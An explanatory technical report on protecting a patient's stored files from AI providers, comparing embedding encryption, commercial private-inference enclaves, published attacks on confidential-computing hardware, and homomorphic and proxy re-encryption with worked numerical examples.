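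Embeddings can reveal information about the original text, even though they look meaningless to a person. Someone who has the same embedding model can at least test guesses, for example by embedding "her cholesterol has risen" and "her cholesterol has fallen" and seeing which is closer to the stored numbers. In *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite earlier, stronger attacks that recovered the original text from embeddings with high fidelity. They conclude that encrypting the files with AES is ineffective if the embeddings are exposed. They didn't repeat these attacks, but they designed their system with them in mind.

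This is a particular problem for per-item access. Nobody needs an index if Ana picks the three files by hand, but if she wants the assistant to find the relevant files for her, it needs embeddings of all 200. A provider that held those embeddings unprotected might be able to reconstruct much of her diary without receiving the diary's data key.

In ppRAG, which Ye and colleagues propose, Ana's device makes the embeddings and encrypts them before uploading them. The encryption multiplies each embedding by a secret number and then shifts it in a random direction, which lets the store compare distances without access to the unencrypted embeddings. The shift is up to three times larger for stored files than for questions.

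Suppose the secret number is 10, and the shifts are at most 1.5 for a file and 0.5 for a question. Ana's question is 0.3 from a blood test and 0.9 from the diary. After encryption, the distance to the blood test is at most 3 + 2 = 5, and to the diary at least 9 − 2 = 7. The store identifies the blood test as the better match and sends the encrypted file to Ana's device.

The larger shifts are meant to hide which stored files resemble each other, but they do so only partly. Two files can shift by up to 3 in total, so with these settings a distance of 0.3 becomes at most 6, while a distance of 1.0 becomes at least 7. The store can still tell these distances apart, so it could detect that two letters are much more alike than a letter and the diary.

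Ye and colleagues also worry that a store might learn from repeated questions, so Ana's device adds further noise to each question before encrypting it. The device then decrypts the files the store returns and adds them to the prompt. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider receives those files in plaintext, just as it would with re-encryption.

### Answers and legal demands

The assistant's answer is another copy of the data, since an explanation of Ana's blood tests has to mention what is in them. The store can't control where that explanation goes. Tronco notes that locking a ChatGPT conversation doesn't remove what ChatGPT remembered from it earlier, and that anyone with an existing link to a shared conversation can still open it. In July 2026, a large number of seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude appeared in Google's search results.

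Courts can also demand stored conversations. According to OpenAI, The New York Times asked for 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, then for 20 million. The newspaper's lawyers argued that another AI company had agreed to hand over 5 million private chats in an unrelated case. OpenAI fought the request. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, reports that the lawsuit compelled the company to produce the 20 million.

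OpenAI said the demand didn't affect its business or API customers. The demand wouldn't have covered an assistant that a clinic had built on the API, but only because of the scope of this request. If the same court had asked Ana's store for her files, the store could have handed over only ciphertexts and re-encryption keys. The newspaper's lawyers would have needed a recipient's secret key to read the files.

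### Who decrypts in existing systems

Re-encryption suits health records because a doctor is supposed to read them. In a 2008 scheme by Ibraimi, Tang and colleagues, a patient sorts records by type and the chosen recipient decrypts them. In the blockchain system for sensor data, the buyer or user likewise holds the final key. An AI company could take the doctor's place without any change to the cryptography, but the company would then read the records.

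When AI agents share data through *AgentCrypt*, whoever runs the receiving agent on an ordinary server can read the data, unless the task uses homomorphic encryption.

Some systems avoid sending the files, so nobody has to decrypt them for anyone else. In federated learning, hospitals or phones each train a model on their own data and share only the resulting changes to the model. Palanisamy and colleagues warn that these changes can leak information. Federated learning is also a way to improve a model, not to ask one about a particular letter. Palanisamy and colleagues' list of privacy techniques that researchers have applied to retrieval systems includes differential privacy, encrypted retrieval, enclaves and secure multi-party computation (in which several computers calculate a result without showing each other their inputs), but not re-encryption.

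*SharedRequest* slightly resembles re-encryption in that an intermediary handles encrypted data on its way to an AI provider. The user encrypts the private details for the provider from the start, so the intermediary doesn't need to convert them. It adds decoys instead. If Ana asks about a cholesterol reading of 4.9, the provider might also receive the same question with readings of 3.8 and 6.1. The provider decrypts and answers them all without knowing which is real, and hides each answer from the intermediary.

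This works best for a question with one or two private details. A blood test with 20 results and five plausible values for each has about 95 trillion combinations, of which the intermediary uses only a few. By the paper's formula, about 35 random combinations give a 95% chance that every value of every result appears at least once. The intermediary also has to discard unrealistic-looking combinations, or the provider could spot the decoys. The designers assume that private details make up a small part of most prompts, but they make up much of a cardiologist's letter. The basic version also fails if the intermediary and the provider collude, although the paper describes an extension for that case.

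Commercial products offer customers control over keys. With Enterprise Key Management (EKM), OpenAI generates a data key, and the customer's key service encrypts it under a master key that the customer manages. This resembles Ana's lockboxes, except that OpenAI also has the data key. OpenAI keeps data keys in memory and checks with the customer's key service every hour, so withdrawing access takes an hour to have an effect, according to OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*. OpenAI can open the customer's stored content until the withdrawal takes effect.

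None of these systems uses re-encryption alone to keep plaintext from the company that runs the model, and no system could while that company holds the recipient's secret key. The systems that do keep plaintext from the company rely on other methods, such as computing on ciphertexts or leaving the data with its owner.

### Lumo

Proton uses re-encryption to forward mail but doesn't mention the technique in its description of Lumo. With Lumo, Ana's device encrypts each request directly for the server that runs the model.

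Each request uses the familiar hybrid method with a new AES key. The request passes through several other Proton systems on its way to the model server, including load balancers and message queues, but none of them can read it. The model server decrypts the request and uses the same AES key to encrypt the reply, a few characters at a time. Proton says that the server keeps no logs and discards the request once it has finished the reply.

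Proton's server is therefore the recipient. Proton acknowledges that the model needs "cleartext messages" and calls the method user-to-Lumo encryption because it doesn't meet the usual definition of end-to-end encryption.

Stored conversations have stronger protection. Ana's device encrypts each conversation with a separate key, encrypts that key with a master key, and encrypts the master key with her public key. Her password protects the matching private key. Proton stores the encrypted conversations but can't decrypt them.

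Both methods are used whenever Ana continues an old conversation. The model server keeps nothing between messages, so her device must resend the whole conversation with each new one. If she pasted in a blood test in March and asks a follow-up question in June, the server receives the blood test again in readable form. Until she asks that question, someone who seizes Proton's stored data gets only ciphertext.

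The server's public key is also static (the same for every request), so someone inside Proton who recorded encrypted requests and later obtained the matching private key could decrypt them all. Proton's promise not to keep requests is the protection against this.

### OpenAI's encryption plans

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company was "very serious" about encrypting ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats, but had no timeline. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reported the remark and explained that this is difficult because a chatbot company is often one of the two parties to the conversation. Axios added that features such as long-term memory also rely on OpenAI having access.

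The client-side encryption that OpenAI put on its long-term roadmap three months later has the same problem. If Ana's device encrypted her messages and only she had the key, OpenAI could store her history without being able to read it, as Proton does. But something would still have to decrypt a message before the model could answer it.

People on ChatGPT's consumer plans have not received this protection so far. Tronco reports that the locked chats of October 2026 are not end-to-end encrypted, and that OpenAI may still keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover the consumer plans either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

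The company has moved faster for businesses. On 25 November 2026, Altman announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference, which runs OpenAI's models in isolated hardware that the company is not supposed to be able to inspect. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI first presented the plan in September. According to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the product is still in alpha and has no published price.

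凤凰网 compares Private Inference with a service that Anthropic announced in September. Customers of Anthropic's service keep their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automated monitoring sends warnings directly to them. This gives them control over the stored data, whereas Private Inference is meant to protect data while the model is using it.

OpenAI may extend this work to consumers. It says in a job advertisement that its Private Computing team is building enclaves and end-to-end encryption for ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices, so that data stay private "even from OpenAI". Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a related team there, is more cautious, calling the field "an open area of exploration" in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for a USENIX security conference. Tetali lists software updates, incidents and users' appeals among the unsolved problems.

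## Making a sealed hardware enclave the recipient

An enclave takes away the provider's control over the memory of the computers that run the model. If the secret key that opens Ana's files exists only inside the enclave, the provider can run a model on them but can't obtain the plaintext, as long as the hardware works as intended.

### From Ana's laptop to the enclave and back

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which are simulated computers, under a control program called a hypervisor. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine. With AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, the processor prevents this by encrypting the memory of protected virtual machines with keys that it never gives to the hypervisor.

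Isolation alone doesn't help Ana, because she can't see from her laptop whether the provider has switched it on or which program is running inside. She needs attestation, a signed statement from the hardware. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it in this form:

Sign(Hash(Code), nonce)

The hash is a short fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code. The nonce is a random number that Ana's laptop has just picked, so the provider can't reuse an old statement. The chip signs both with a secret key that its hardware protects. Ana's laptop checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, then checks that the fingerprint belongs to a program that someone she trusts has examined.

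She also needs a public key to encrypt to, and proof that the matching secret key is inside the enclave. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how WhatsApp does this. Software in the enclave makes a new key pair for each connection and includes a fingerprint of the public key in the statement that the chip signs. The phone checks the statement and sends nothing if any part of it is wrong. Otherwise, the phone and the enclave agree on a temporary encryption key. The request then passes through Meta's load balancers, which can't decrypt it.

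Software inside the enclave decrypts the request and runs the model on the plaintext. It encrypts the answer before sending it back, so only the user's device can open it.

The answer can still reveal what was in the files. Duddu and He point out that a model in an enclave can leak one person's data in its reply to another, so their system trains the model not to repeat sensitive text and rewords any answer that still contains it. This matters less to Ana because only she gets the explanation of her blood tests, but it would matter if the assistant also sent messages or looked things up for her.

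### Confidential GPUs

Large models run mainly on graphics processors, or GPUs, so protecting the main processor isn't enough. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that this mode needs an AMD or Intel enclave on the main processor. Software in that enclave checks the GPU's attestation, then encrypts everything that passes between the two chips.

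The GPU calculates as fast as usual in this mode. The delay comes from encrypting and decrypting data whenever the two processors exchange it, and a larger model spends more time calculating between exchanges. Biderman and colleagues measured the effect in 2025 on models with 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Test | Cost of the enclave |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 4 to 16 requests at once | About 28.5% slower |
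| 8 billion parameters, 4 to 16 requests at once | About 4.6% slower |
| 3 billion parameters, average over all group sizes | 22% fewer queries per second |
| 32 billion parameters, average over all group sizes | 0.3% fewer queries per second |
| Attestation at the start of a chat | 2 to 6 seconds |

Groups of 4 to 16 requests are typical of online chat. The slowdown grew considerably with groups of 32 or more, which are common when a company processes documents in bulk. Ana would probably notice only the wait for attestation when asking her question about three files.

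These figures come from a research prototype on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its virtual machine ran closed-source code, so anyone using the prototype had to trust Microsoft as well as the chip makers.

The largest models also need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links. Meta acknowledges that on the H100's generation of hardware, neither these links nor the GPU's own memory is encrypted. It argues that an attack is difficult because of the links' speed, the chips' packaging and the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting the data. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the links, and Meta says it is evaluating such hardware.

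*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Talaria, a research system that keeps the GPU outside the enclave. The prompt stays in an enclave on the main processor, while an ordinary cloud GPU does the multiplications that involve the model's parameters. The enclave adds random values to the numbers before sending them to the GPU, then subtracts their effect from the result. The final answer is identical to the original model's.

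The tested attacks could reconstruct over 97.5% of the tokens without this protection, but an average of 1.34% with it. The design also keeps the model's parameters secret from the user, which matters to a company that sells access to them. But it assumes the cloud provider follows the protocol, and it doesn't protect against physical attacks or attacks that measure how the processor behaves.

### Services that use enclaves

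Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) introduced a service that lets iPhones, iPads and Macs send difficult requests to larger models in Apple's data centres. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for its Gemini models. Brave (2026) announced in October that its browser assistant, Leo, would encrypt chats with one of its models, GLM 5.3 Flash, in the same general way.

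All four companies say that nobody except the user, not even their own staff, can read a request. However, they use different machines, and their devices send different kinds of data.

| Service | Where the model runs | What the device sends |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Servers with Apple's own chips and, since June 2026, also Google Cloud | The prompt and the personal data that go with it |
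| WhatsApp Private Processing | Meta's servers, with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Messages for the model to summarise, or a question with the earlier conversation |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google's servers, with AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | A query and its context, which can include sound, messages or what is on the screen |
| Brave Leo, with GLM 5.3 Flash | NVIDIA-backed hardware run by another company, NEAR AI | The user's prompts |

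In each of these services, the user's device opens the files and puts their text in the request. The enclave gets no key for opening selected files in an encrypted archive. If Ana attached her two blood tests and the letter, the enclave would receive those three and have no way to open the other 197. The app on her device, not the encryption, therefore determines which items the enclave receives.

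Some apps give users more control over that choice than others. Meta says that it can't make a phone send anything to Private Processing unless the user acts, and that WhatsApp users can stop others from using AI features on their shared chats. Google designed its service partly for assistants that anticipate what people need, so a user may not pick each item.

WhatsApp's web search sends some information out of the enclave. The model can start a search for current information by writing a query based on the conversation. The query goes in plaintext to Meta's other servers and then to a search engine. Meta removes the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters and allows up to five per prompt, so one prompt could still send out 500 characters about Ana's cholesterol. The app shows her the queries, and she can turn the feature off.

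Private Processing otherwise keeps nothing between requests. The phone resends the earlier conversation each time, as Lumo users' devices do, and the server doesn't save the kind of calculations that OpenAI's service may cache for up to a day. Apple likewise deletes a request after answering it. Its servers also make new random keys for their storage at every restart, so nobody can recover data stored before the restart.

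### What outsiders can check

Ana can use attestation to check which program is running, but not whether that program protects her data. A program that copied every prompt to a log would pass attestation if its fingerprint was on the approved list, so someone has to examine the code that each fingerprint identifies.

Apple offers researchers the most complete access, according to these companies' own descriptions. It lists all the software that runs on its servers in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and publishes the programs themselves within 90 days. An iPhone won't send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. Researchers can also run a slightly modified version of that software on a Mac.

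Meta records its software in a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Phones check Cloudflare's signature, but according to a footnote in Meta's document, the log is a simple list without the cryptographic structure that would make later changes easy to detect. Eligible researchers can inspect the programs, but the models and Meta's instructions to the models stay private. WhatsApp users can export a report of what their phone sent, together with the attestation.

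*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues from a 12-week review, eight of them high severity. One issue was that attestations weren't guaranteed to be fresh, so a phone might have accepted an old one. Meta's current design includes the phone's nonce in every attestation.

With Google's service, users depend more on Google's own checks. Google examines each server's attestation internally and gives a secret key to the servers that pass. The user's device then checks that the server has this key. Google publishes fingerprints of its programs, but at launch in November 2025 it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the service's overall design and Google's AI chips, but did not review the AMD enclave platform or the phone apps.

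In a post copied to a Windows forum, *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*, Brave says that anyone can audit the code in Leo's enclave. The browser sends the encrypted prompt through Brave's gateway, which hides the user's IP address from NEAR AI, so Brave knows where a prompt came from but can't read it.

Moxie Marlinspike, who built the messaging app Signal, runs a chatbot called Confer. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his statement that only users, not he, can read their chats. As with the other services, checking this requires attestation and code that outsiders can examine.

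### Encrypting straight to the enclave

With Apple, Meta, Google and Brave, the user's device encrypts each request directly for the enclave, or for the first of several protected servers, which pass it on over encrypted connections. None of the four companies uses proxy re-encryption for this. Apple's devices wrap each request's key separately for each of a small group of servers they have verified, which is the same key wrapping that Ana could use for her three data keys.

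Anthropic has described research that comes somewhat closer to Ana's stored lockboxes. Its system uses attestation to decide which software may use the keys that decrypt a customer's data, but no proxy converts the existing ciphertexts for a new recipient. None of these designs makes an enclave the recipient of converted ciphertexts.

One reason the two methods are hard to combine is that an enclave's public key may change. Re-encryption lets Ana go offline only while the recipient keeps the same public key, but WhatsApp's enclaves create a new one for every connection, so a re-encryption key made for one connection would not work for the next. If her device has to be online to check each new key, it can wrap the data keys itself, without re-encryption.

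A long-lived enclave key would avoid this, but anyone who extracted it could open everything the store had ever converted for that enclave. The static key of Proton's Lumo server poses a similar risk.

### Attacks on the hardware

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the protection these services rely on. Some attacks require physical access to the server, while others require only control of its software.

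In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker needs physical access to a server and some cheap electronics. According to SecurityWeek, two similar attacks from the same year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on newer DDR5 memory, so it affects current Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines. It exposed secret keys, including attestation keys, and the researchers showed that it also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

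Stealing an attestation key can do more damage than reading one server's memory, because the attacker can use the key to sign a statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine enclave running an approved program. Ana's laptop would accept the statement and encrypt her files to a key that the attacker holds.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for this because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel doesn't plan one either, according to SC Media.

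In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another physical attack, which uses a small, inexpensive device that a person with access to the server can install in minutes. The device can interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD hardware, and on Intel TDX an attacker can also use it to forge attestation.

The software attacks are more worrying in one respect. A dishonest cloud company, which is the kind of attacker enclaves should stop, could carry them out without sending anybody into the data centre.

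| Attack | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the host's software | Full access to protected memory on AMD servers, and forged attestation |
| Mior, September 2026 | Control of the host's software | Reading and changing protected memory on AMD servers, and forged attestation |
| SKYFALL | Privileged software on the machine | Data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors |

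Tom's Hardware reports that the Fabricked attack, from ETH Zurich, succeeded every time the researchers tried it. *Mior* (2026) describes a different attack on the same part of AMD's system. AMD gave the flaw described in *SKYFALL* an official vulnerability number. Intel's technology has had similar problems. *TDXRay* concerns a cloud operator who controls the host's software, and its researchers warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about it in November 2025.

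WhatsApp and Google use AMD SEV-SNP, while Apple's newer servers at Google use Intel TDX. Whether an attack works on a particular server also depends on its exact hardware and installed updates.

Attestation can also fail while the chip's protection remains intact. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert a connection set up through attestation so that the user's device verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

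### Chip makers, reviewers and custody of the machine

Instead of trusting the AI provider's promises, Ana now has to trust several other parties. The first is the chip maker, because every check her laptop makes ultimately relies on the chip maker's signature. WhatsApp has AMD's root key built into the app, and Meta's security analysis explicitly excludes attackers who collude with the hardware vendors. A company that could sign false statements with AMD's keys could pass off any computer as an enclave.

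Apple tries to rely less on any single manufacturer. It moved some requests to Google's data centres on 8 June 2026, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported the same day. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip called Titan. If compromising a component could expose user data, the attestation of its software must depend on at least two independent vendors. Apple still decides which software its devices accept. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

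Ana must also trust whoever reviews the code, since she is unlikely to read an operating system's code herself. The reviews of Meta's and Google's systems were useful, but each covers the software at a particular time, and Meta releases a new version of its base system every week. Although the log can show that the software has changed, somebody still has to read the new version.

Physical custody is harder to check from outside. AMD and Intel do not guarantee that their enclaves withstand physical attacks, so the operator has to keep attackers away from the machines. Meta and Google rely on data-centre security for this. For its own servers, Apple takes detailed images of the components at the factory and seals each machine with a tamper switch. It inspects the machines again on arrival, with an outside observer monitoring the process. For the servers at Google, Apple keeps a tamper-evident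 list of all the hardware.

Apple, Meta and Google also send requests through other companies' relays, which hide the user's internet address, so an attacker who had tampered with one server couldn't easily direct Ana's requests to it. If each request went to one of 10,000 servers at random, the attacker would see about one request in 10,000 and couldn't choose whose. This protects Ana well against someone who wants her files in particular, but less well against an operator willing to tamper with every machine.

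The operator also has the easiest physical access to the hardware. The operator is NEAR AI for Leo, Google for Apple's newer servers, and Meta for WhatsApp, where Meta is the company the enclave is supposed to keep out.

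## Computing on the data while it stays encrypted

An enclave has to withstand attacks because it holds Ana's plaintext. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the model does its arithmetic on ciphertexts. The AI provider still controls its computers' memory, but that memory contains no plaintext to protect.

Ana's laptop makes an FHE key pair and a set of evaluation keys. It keeps the secret key and sends the evaluation keys to the provider. When she has a question, the laptop opens the two blood tests and the letter, encrypts their contents under her FHE key and uploads the ciphertexts. The provider's server uses the evaluation keys to run the model on them. The answer is also encrypted, and only Ana's secret key can decrypt it.

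She has to be online for this, since the server can't run the model directly on the AES ciphertexts in her store. Her laptop also selects what to encrypt, so the provider gets nothing from the other 197 files.

### Adding and multiplying ciphertexts

Cohen and colleagues built their lattice re-encryption scheme on BGV, an FHE scheme that lets a server calculate with numbers it can't see. BGV uses polynomials with thousands of coefficients, but small whole numbers are enough to explain the idea.

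Suppose that all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 1001, and that the messages are single digits. Ana's secret key, s, is 3. To encrypt the digit 4, her laptop picks a random number, 612, and a small random amount of noise, 2. It then chooses c0 so that

c0 + 612·s = 4 + 10·2

The ciphertext is (190, 612). To decrypt it, Ana calculates 190 + 612 × 3 = 2026, which leaves a remainder of 24. The last digit, 4, is the message, and the 2 in front of it is the noise.

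The noise protects the key. Without it, anyone who knew that this ciphertext contained a 4 could solve the equation for s. The noise adds a second unknown, so one equation is no longer enough. Guessing is easy with numbers this small, but cryptographers believe it is infeasible with polynomials of realistic size.

Suppose the laptop encrypts the digit 3 with a noise of 1, which gives (264, 250). Without knowing s, the server can add the two ciphertexts by adding their corresponding parts. The result is (454, 862), which Ana decrypts to 37, and the last digit, 7, is the correct sum. The server can also multiply ciphertexts, but the noise then grows much faster.

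| Calculation | What Ana gets with her key | Last digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 + 3 | 37 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 × 3 = 12 | 24 × 13 = 312 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 | 312 × 13 = 4056, which leaves 52 | 2 | 6 |

In the last row, the noise has pushed the total past 1001, so taking the remainder destroys the message. A larger modulus allows more multiplications but makes every ciphertext bigger and every operation slower.

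### Evaluation keys and bootstrapping

Multiplying two ciphertexts also produces a longer one. Each original is a pair of numbers, but the product has three parts, here (110, 860, 848). To decrypt it, Ana needs both her key s and its square: 110 + 860·s + 848·s² leaves 312. Another multiplication would add an s³ term, and the ciphertexts would keep growing.

The server avoids this with an evaluation key, which is an encryption of s² under s. It uses the key to replace the part that needs s² with an ordinary pair that needs only s. This is called key switching, because it moves a ciphertext from one secret key (s²) to another (s). The evaluation key is circular, since it encrypts a value calculated from Ana's secret key under that same key. Blaze and colleagues worried about this kind of circularity in 1998, and FHE schemes rely on the assumption that it does no harm.

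Key switching doesn't remove noise, so the server also needs bootstrapping, an idea from Craig Gentry's 2009 thesis. The server takes a ciphertext that is nearly full of noise, as (190, 612) might be after many operations, and an encryption of Ana's secret key. It then computes the decryption formula inside another layer of encryption, so it never sees the message. It can easily compute an encrypted version of 190 + 612·s. Taking the remainder and extracting the last digit are much harder, because the server has to build them from additions and multiplications. The result is a new encryption of the same message, with only the noise that this calculation added.

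With bootstrapping, a server can carry out calculations of any length. It is also usually the slowest part.

### Key switching as proxy re-encryption

An evaluation key converts ciphertexts from key s² to key s, both of which belong to Ana. If the target key belongs to Bob instead, the same operation is proxy re-encryption. Polyakov, Rohloff, Sahu and Vaikuntanathan built two schemes this way in *Fast Proxy Re-Encryption for Publish/Subscribe Systems* (2017), both one-way, multi-hop and CPA secure. The OpenFHE library re-encrypts using the key switching that its FHE schemes already needed for multiplication, according to one of its developers in the project forum thread *Proxy Re-Encryption (PRE) for BinFHE*.

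Bob's secret key, t, is 7. The store needs to turn (190, 612) into a ciphertext that Bob can open, so it has to replace 612·s with something that depends on t. Ana could give it an encryption of s under Bob's public key, and the store could multiply that by 612. But this would also multiply the noise in that encryption by 612. With a noise of 1, Bob would get 138 and read the message as 8 instead of 4.

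The solution is to split 612 into its digits, 6, 1 and 2. Ana makes three encryptions under Bob's key, one each of 100·s, 10·s and s. The store multiplies each by the matching digit, so the noise grows by a factor of at most 9. In general, if the second part of a ciphertext is c1 and its digits in base w are d_0, d_1 and so on, each piece of the re-encryption key is a pair (k_i, k'_i) for which

k_i + k'_i·t = w^i·s + p·e_i

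where e_i is noise and p is 10 in the example. The converted ciphertext is

(c0 + Σ d_i·k_i, Σ d_i·k'_i)

and Bob decrypts it to m + p·(e + Σ d_i·e_i), which is the original message with somewhat more noise.

| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Ana's ciphertext for the digit 4 | (190, 612) |
| Piece for 100·s | (716, 85) |
| Piece for 10·s | (26, 431) |
| Piece for s | (664, 908) |
| First part of the converted ciphertext | 190 + 6 × 716 + 1 × 26 + 2 × 664 = 5840, which leaves 835 |
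| Second part | 6 × 85 + 1 × 431 + 2 × 908 = 2757, which leaves 755 |
| Bob decrypts | 835 + 755 × 7 = 6120, which leaves 114, so the digit is 4 |

*A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) describes the same procedure with powers of two instead of ten. It requires that nobody without Bob's secret key can tell the pieces from random numbers, so a store acting alone learns nothing about s from them.

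Bob can use them to find Ana's secret key. If the store gives him the piece (664, 908), he calculates 664 + 908 × 7 = 7020, which leaves 13. The last digit, 3, is the key. This is why an answer in another OpenFHE forum thread, *Is there a reference to CKKS proxy re-encryption used in openFHE?*, warns that the re-encryption key must not reach the party that holds the new secret key. If the store and Bob collude, these schemes fail as completely as the 1998 scheme did. The re-encryption key is much like the one in Cohen's deliberately bad scheme, an encryption of Ana's secret key for Bob, but a properly working store uses it in a calculation and doesn't send it on to him.

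### Hiding the old key with noise

Even if the store keeps the re-encryption key to itself, Bob can learn something from the noise. He decrypted the converted ciphertext to 114. The message is 4, so the remaining 110 is noise, of which 90 comes from the conversion and 20 was already in Ana's original ciphertext. If Bob has a copy of the original and can work out that its share was 20, he knows that

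190 + 612·s = 24

and s is the only unknown. Cohen's attack on PICADOR did this on a realistic scale, with many equations and as many unknowns. A scheme that leaks in this way can't be HRA secure.

The standard remedy is noise flooding, in which the store adds enough new noise to hide the old noise. In the example, it could add 500 to the first part of the ciphertext. Bob would get 614, which still ends in 4, but he would not know how much of the 610 came from Ana. A modulus of 1001 leaves little room for the added noise, so real schemes that use flooding need a much larger modulus.

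To convert a ciphertext, Cohen and colleagues' scheme adds a fresh encryption of zero under the owner's public key, then the flooding noise, then switches keys. Finally it divides the ciphertext and the modulus by the same factor, which shrinks the noise again. The flooding noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of

σ = √(12τ) · 2^(ν/2) · t

where t is now the largest noise that has to be hidden, τ is the number of conversions an attacker may see, and ν is the security level in bits against an attacker with unlimited computing power. For 2^18 conversions and ν = 48, the values that Cohen and colleagues used in their tests, σ is about 30 billion times t.

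That explains most of the cost of HRA security in their measurements, which they made on one thread of a desktop processor.

| | CPA secure only | HRA secure |
|---|---|---|
| Making a re-encryption key, for one conversion | 0.50 ms | 1.00 ms |
| Converting a ciphertext once | 0.19 ms | 2.04 ms |
| Size of the converted ciphertext | 16.8 KB | 65.0 KB |
| Re-encryption key, for a chain of 13 conversions | 97 KB | 25.5 MB |
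| First conversion in that chain | 0.39 ms | 103 ms |
| Converted ciphertext at the start of that chain | 32.8 KB | 6.5 MB |

One ciphertext is large enough to hold a 256-bit AES key, so either version is fast for Ana's lockboxes. The long chains suit a mobile network that passes keys from one untrusted computer to the next, the use Cohen and colleagues intended. On a one-gigabit-per-second network, sending those ciphertexts takes about as long as converting them. The owner-encrypted scheme by Yin and colleagues avoids flooding on this scale.

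Bootstrapping would also solve the problem. If the store bootstraps with Ana's secret key encrypted under Bob's public key, the message comes out encrypted for Bob, and the rounding removes the old noise. Gentry proposed this kind of re-encryption in his thesis, but Cohen and colleagues consider it inefficient to bootstrap at every conversion.

Most encrypted language models use an FHE scheme called CKKS. According to *Is there a reference to CKKS proxy re-encryption used in openFHE?*, the OpenFHE library offers re-encryption for CKKS only in the CPA-secure version and in one that adds a fixed amount of noise. The fully flooded version is harder to achieve for CKKS because it would significantly increase the factor by which the scheme scales its numbers. Cohen and colleagues write that their method can extend to CKKS, but they implemented it for BGV. A developer who re-encrypted the inputs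 or outputs of an encrypted language model with this library would therefore not get the proven HRA security that the BGV version has.

### A language model made of additions and multiplications

CKKS suits neural networks because it works with decimal numbers and packs thousands of them into one ciphertext. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, explain that a server can add these packed lists, multiply them position by position, or rotate them so that every number shifts along the list. Every computation in the model has to be built from these three operations.

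For example, to add up the list (1, 2, 3, 4), the server rotates it by two places and adds the result to the original, which gives (4, 6, 4, 6). It then rotates this new list by one place and adds again to get (10, 10, 10, 10). Multiplying encrypted text by a model's parameters takes an enormous number of these steps. Each rotation rearranges the secret key along with the data, so it requires key switching, and the server needs an evaluation key for every rotation distance it uses directly.

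A server can't look up encrypted tokens in the model's table in the usual way, so the user's device does this step in the systems that Lim and colleagues describe. The device splits the text into tokens, fetches their rows from the table and encrypts the rows.

The model also uses functions that additions and multiplications can't reproduce exactly. When it processes a word, it gives each relevant word in the text a score for how much it matters. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The server can't do the exponentiation or the division directly, so it approximates them.

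For the powers of e, it can use the formula

e^x ≈ (1 + x/2^k)^(2^k)

with k equal to 7 or 8. When k is 7, the server divides x by 128, adds 1 and squares the result seven times. For x = 1 this gives about 2.708, while the true value is about 2.718.

The server can use Newton's method for division. To find 1/a, it starts with a rough guess, x, and repeatedly replaces it with x·(2 − a·x). If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next two values are 0.24 and 0.2496, close to the correct answer of 0.25. The server has to fix the number of rounds beforehand because it can't see when the answer is good enough.

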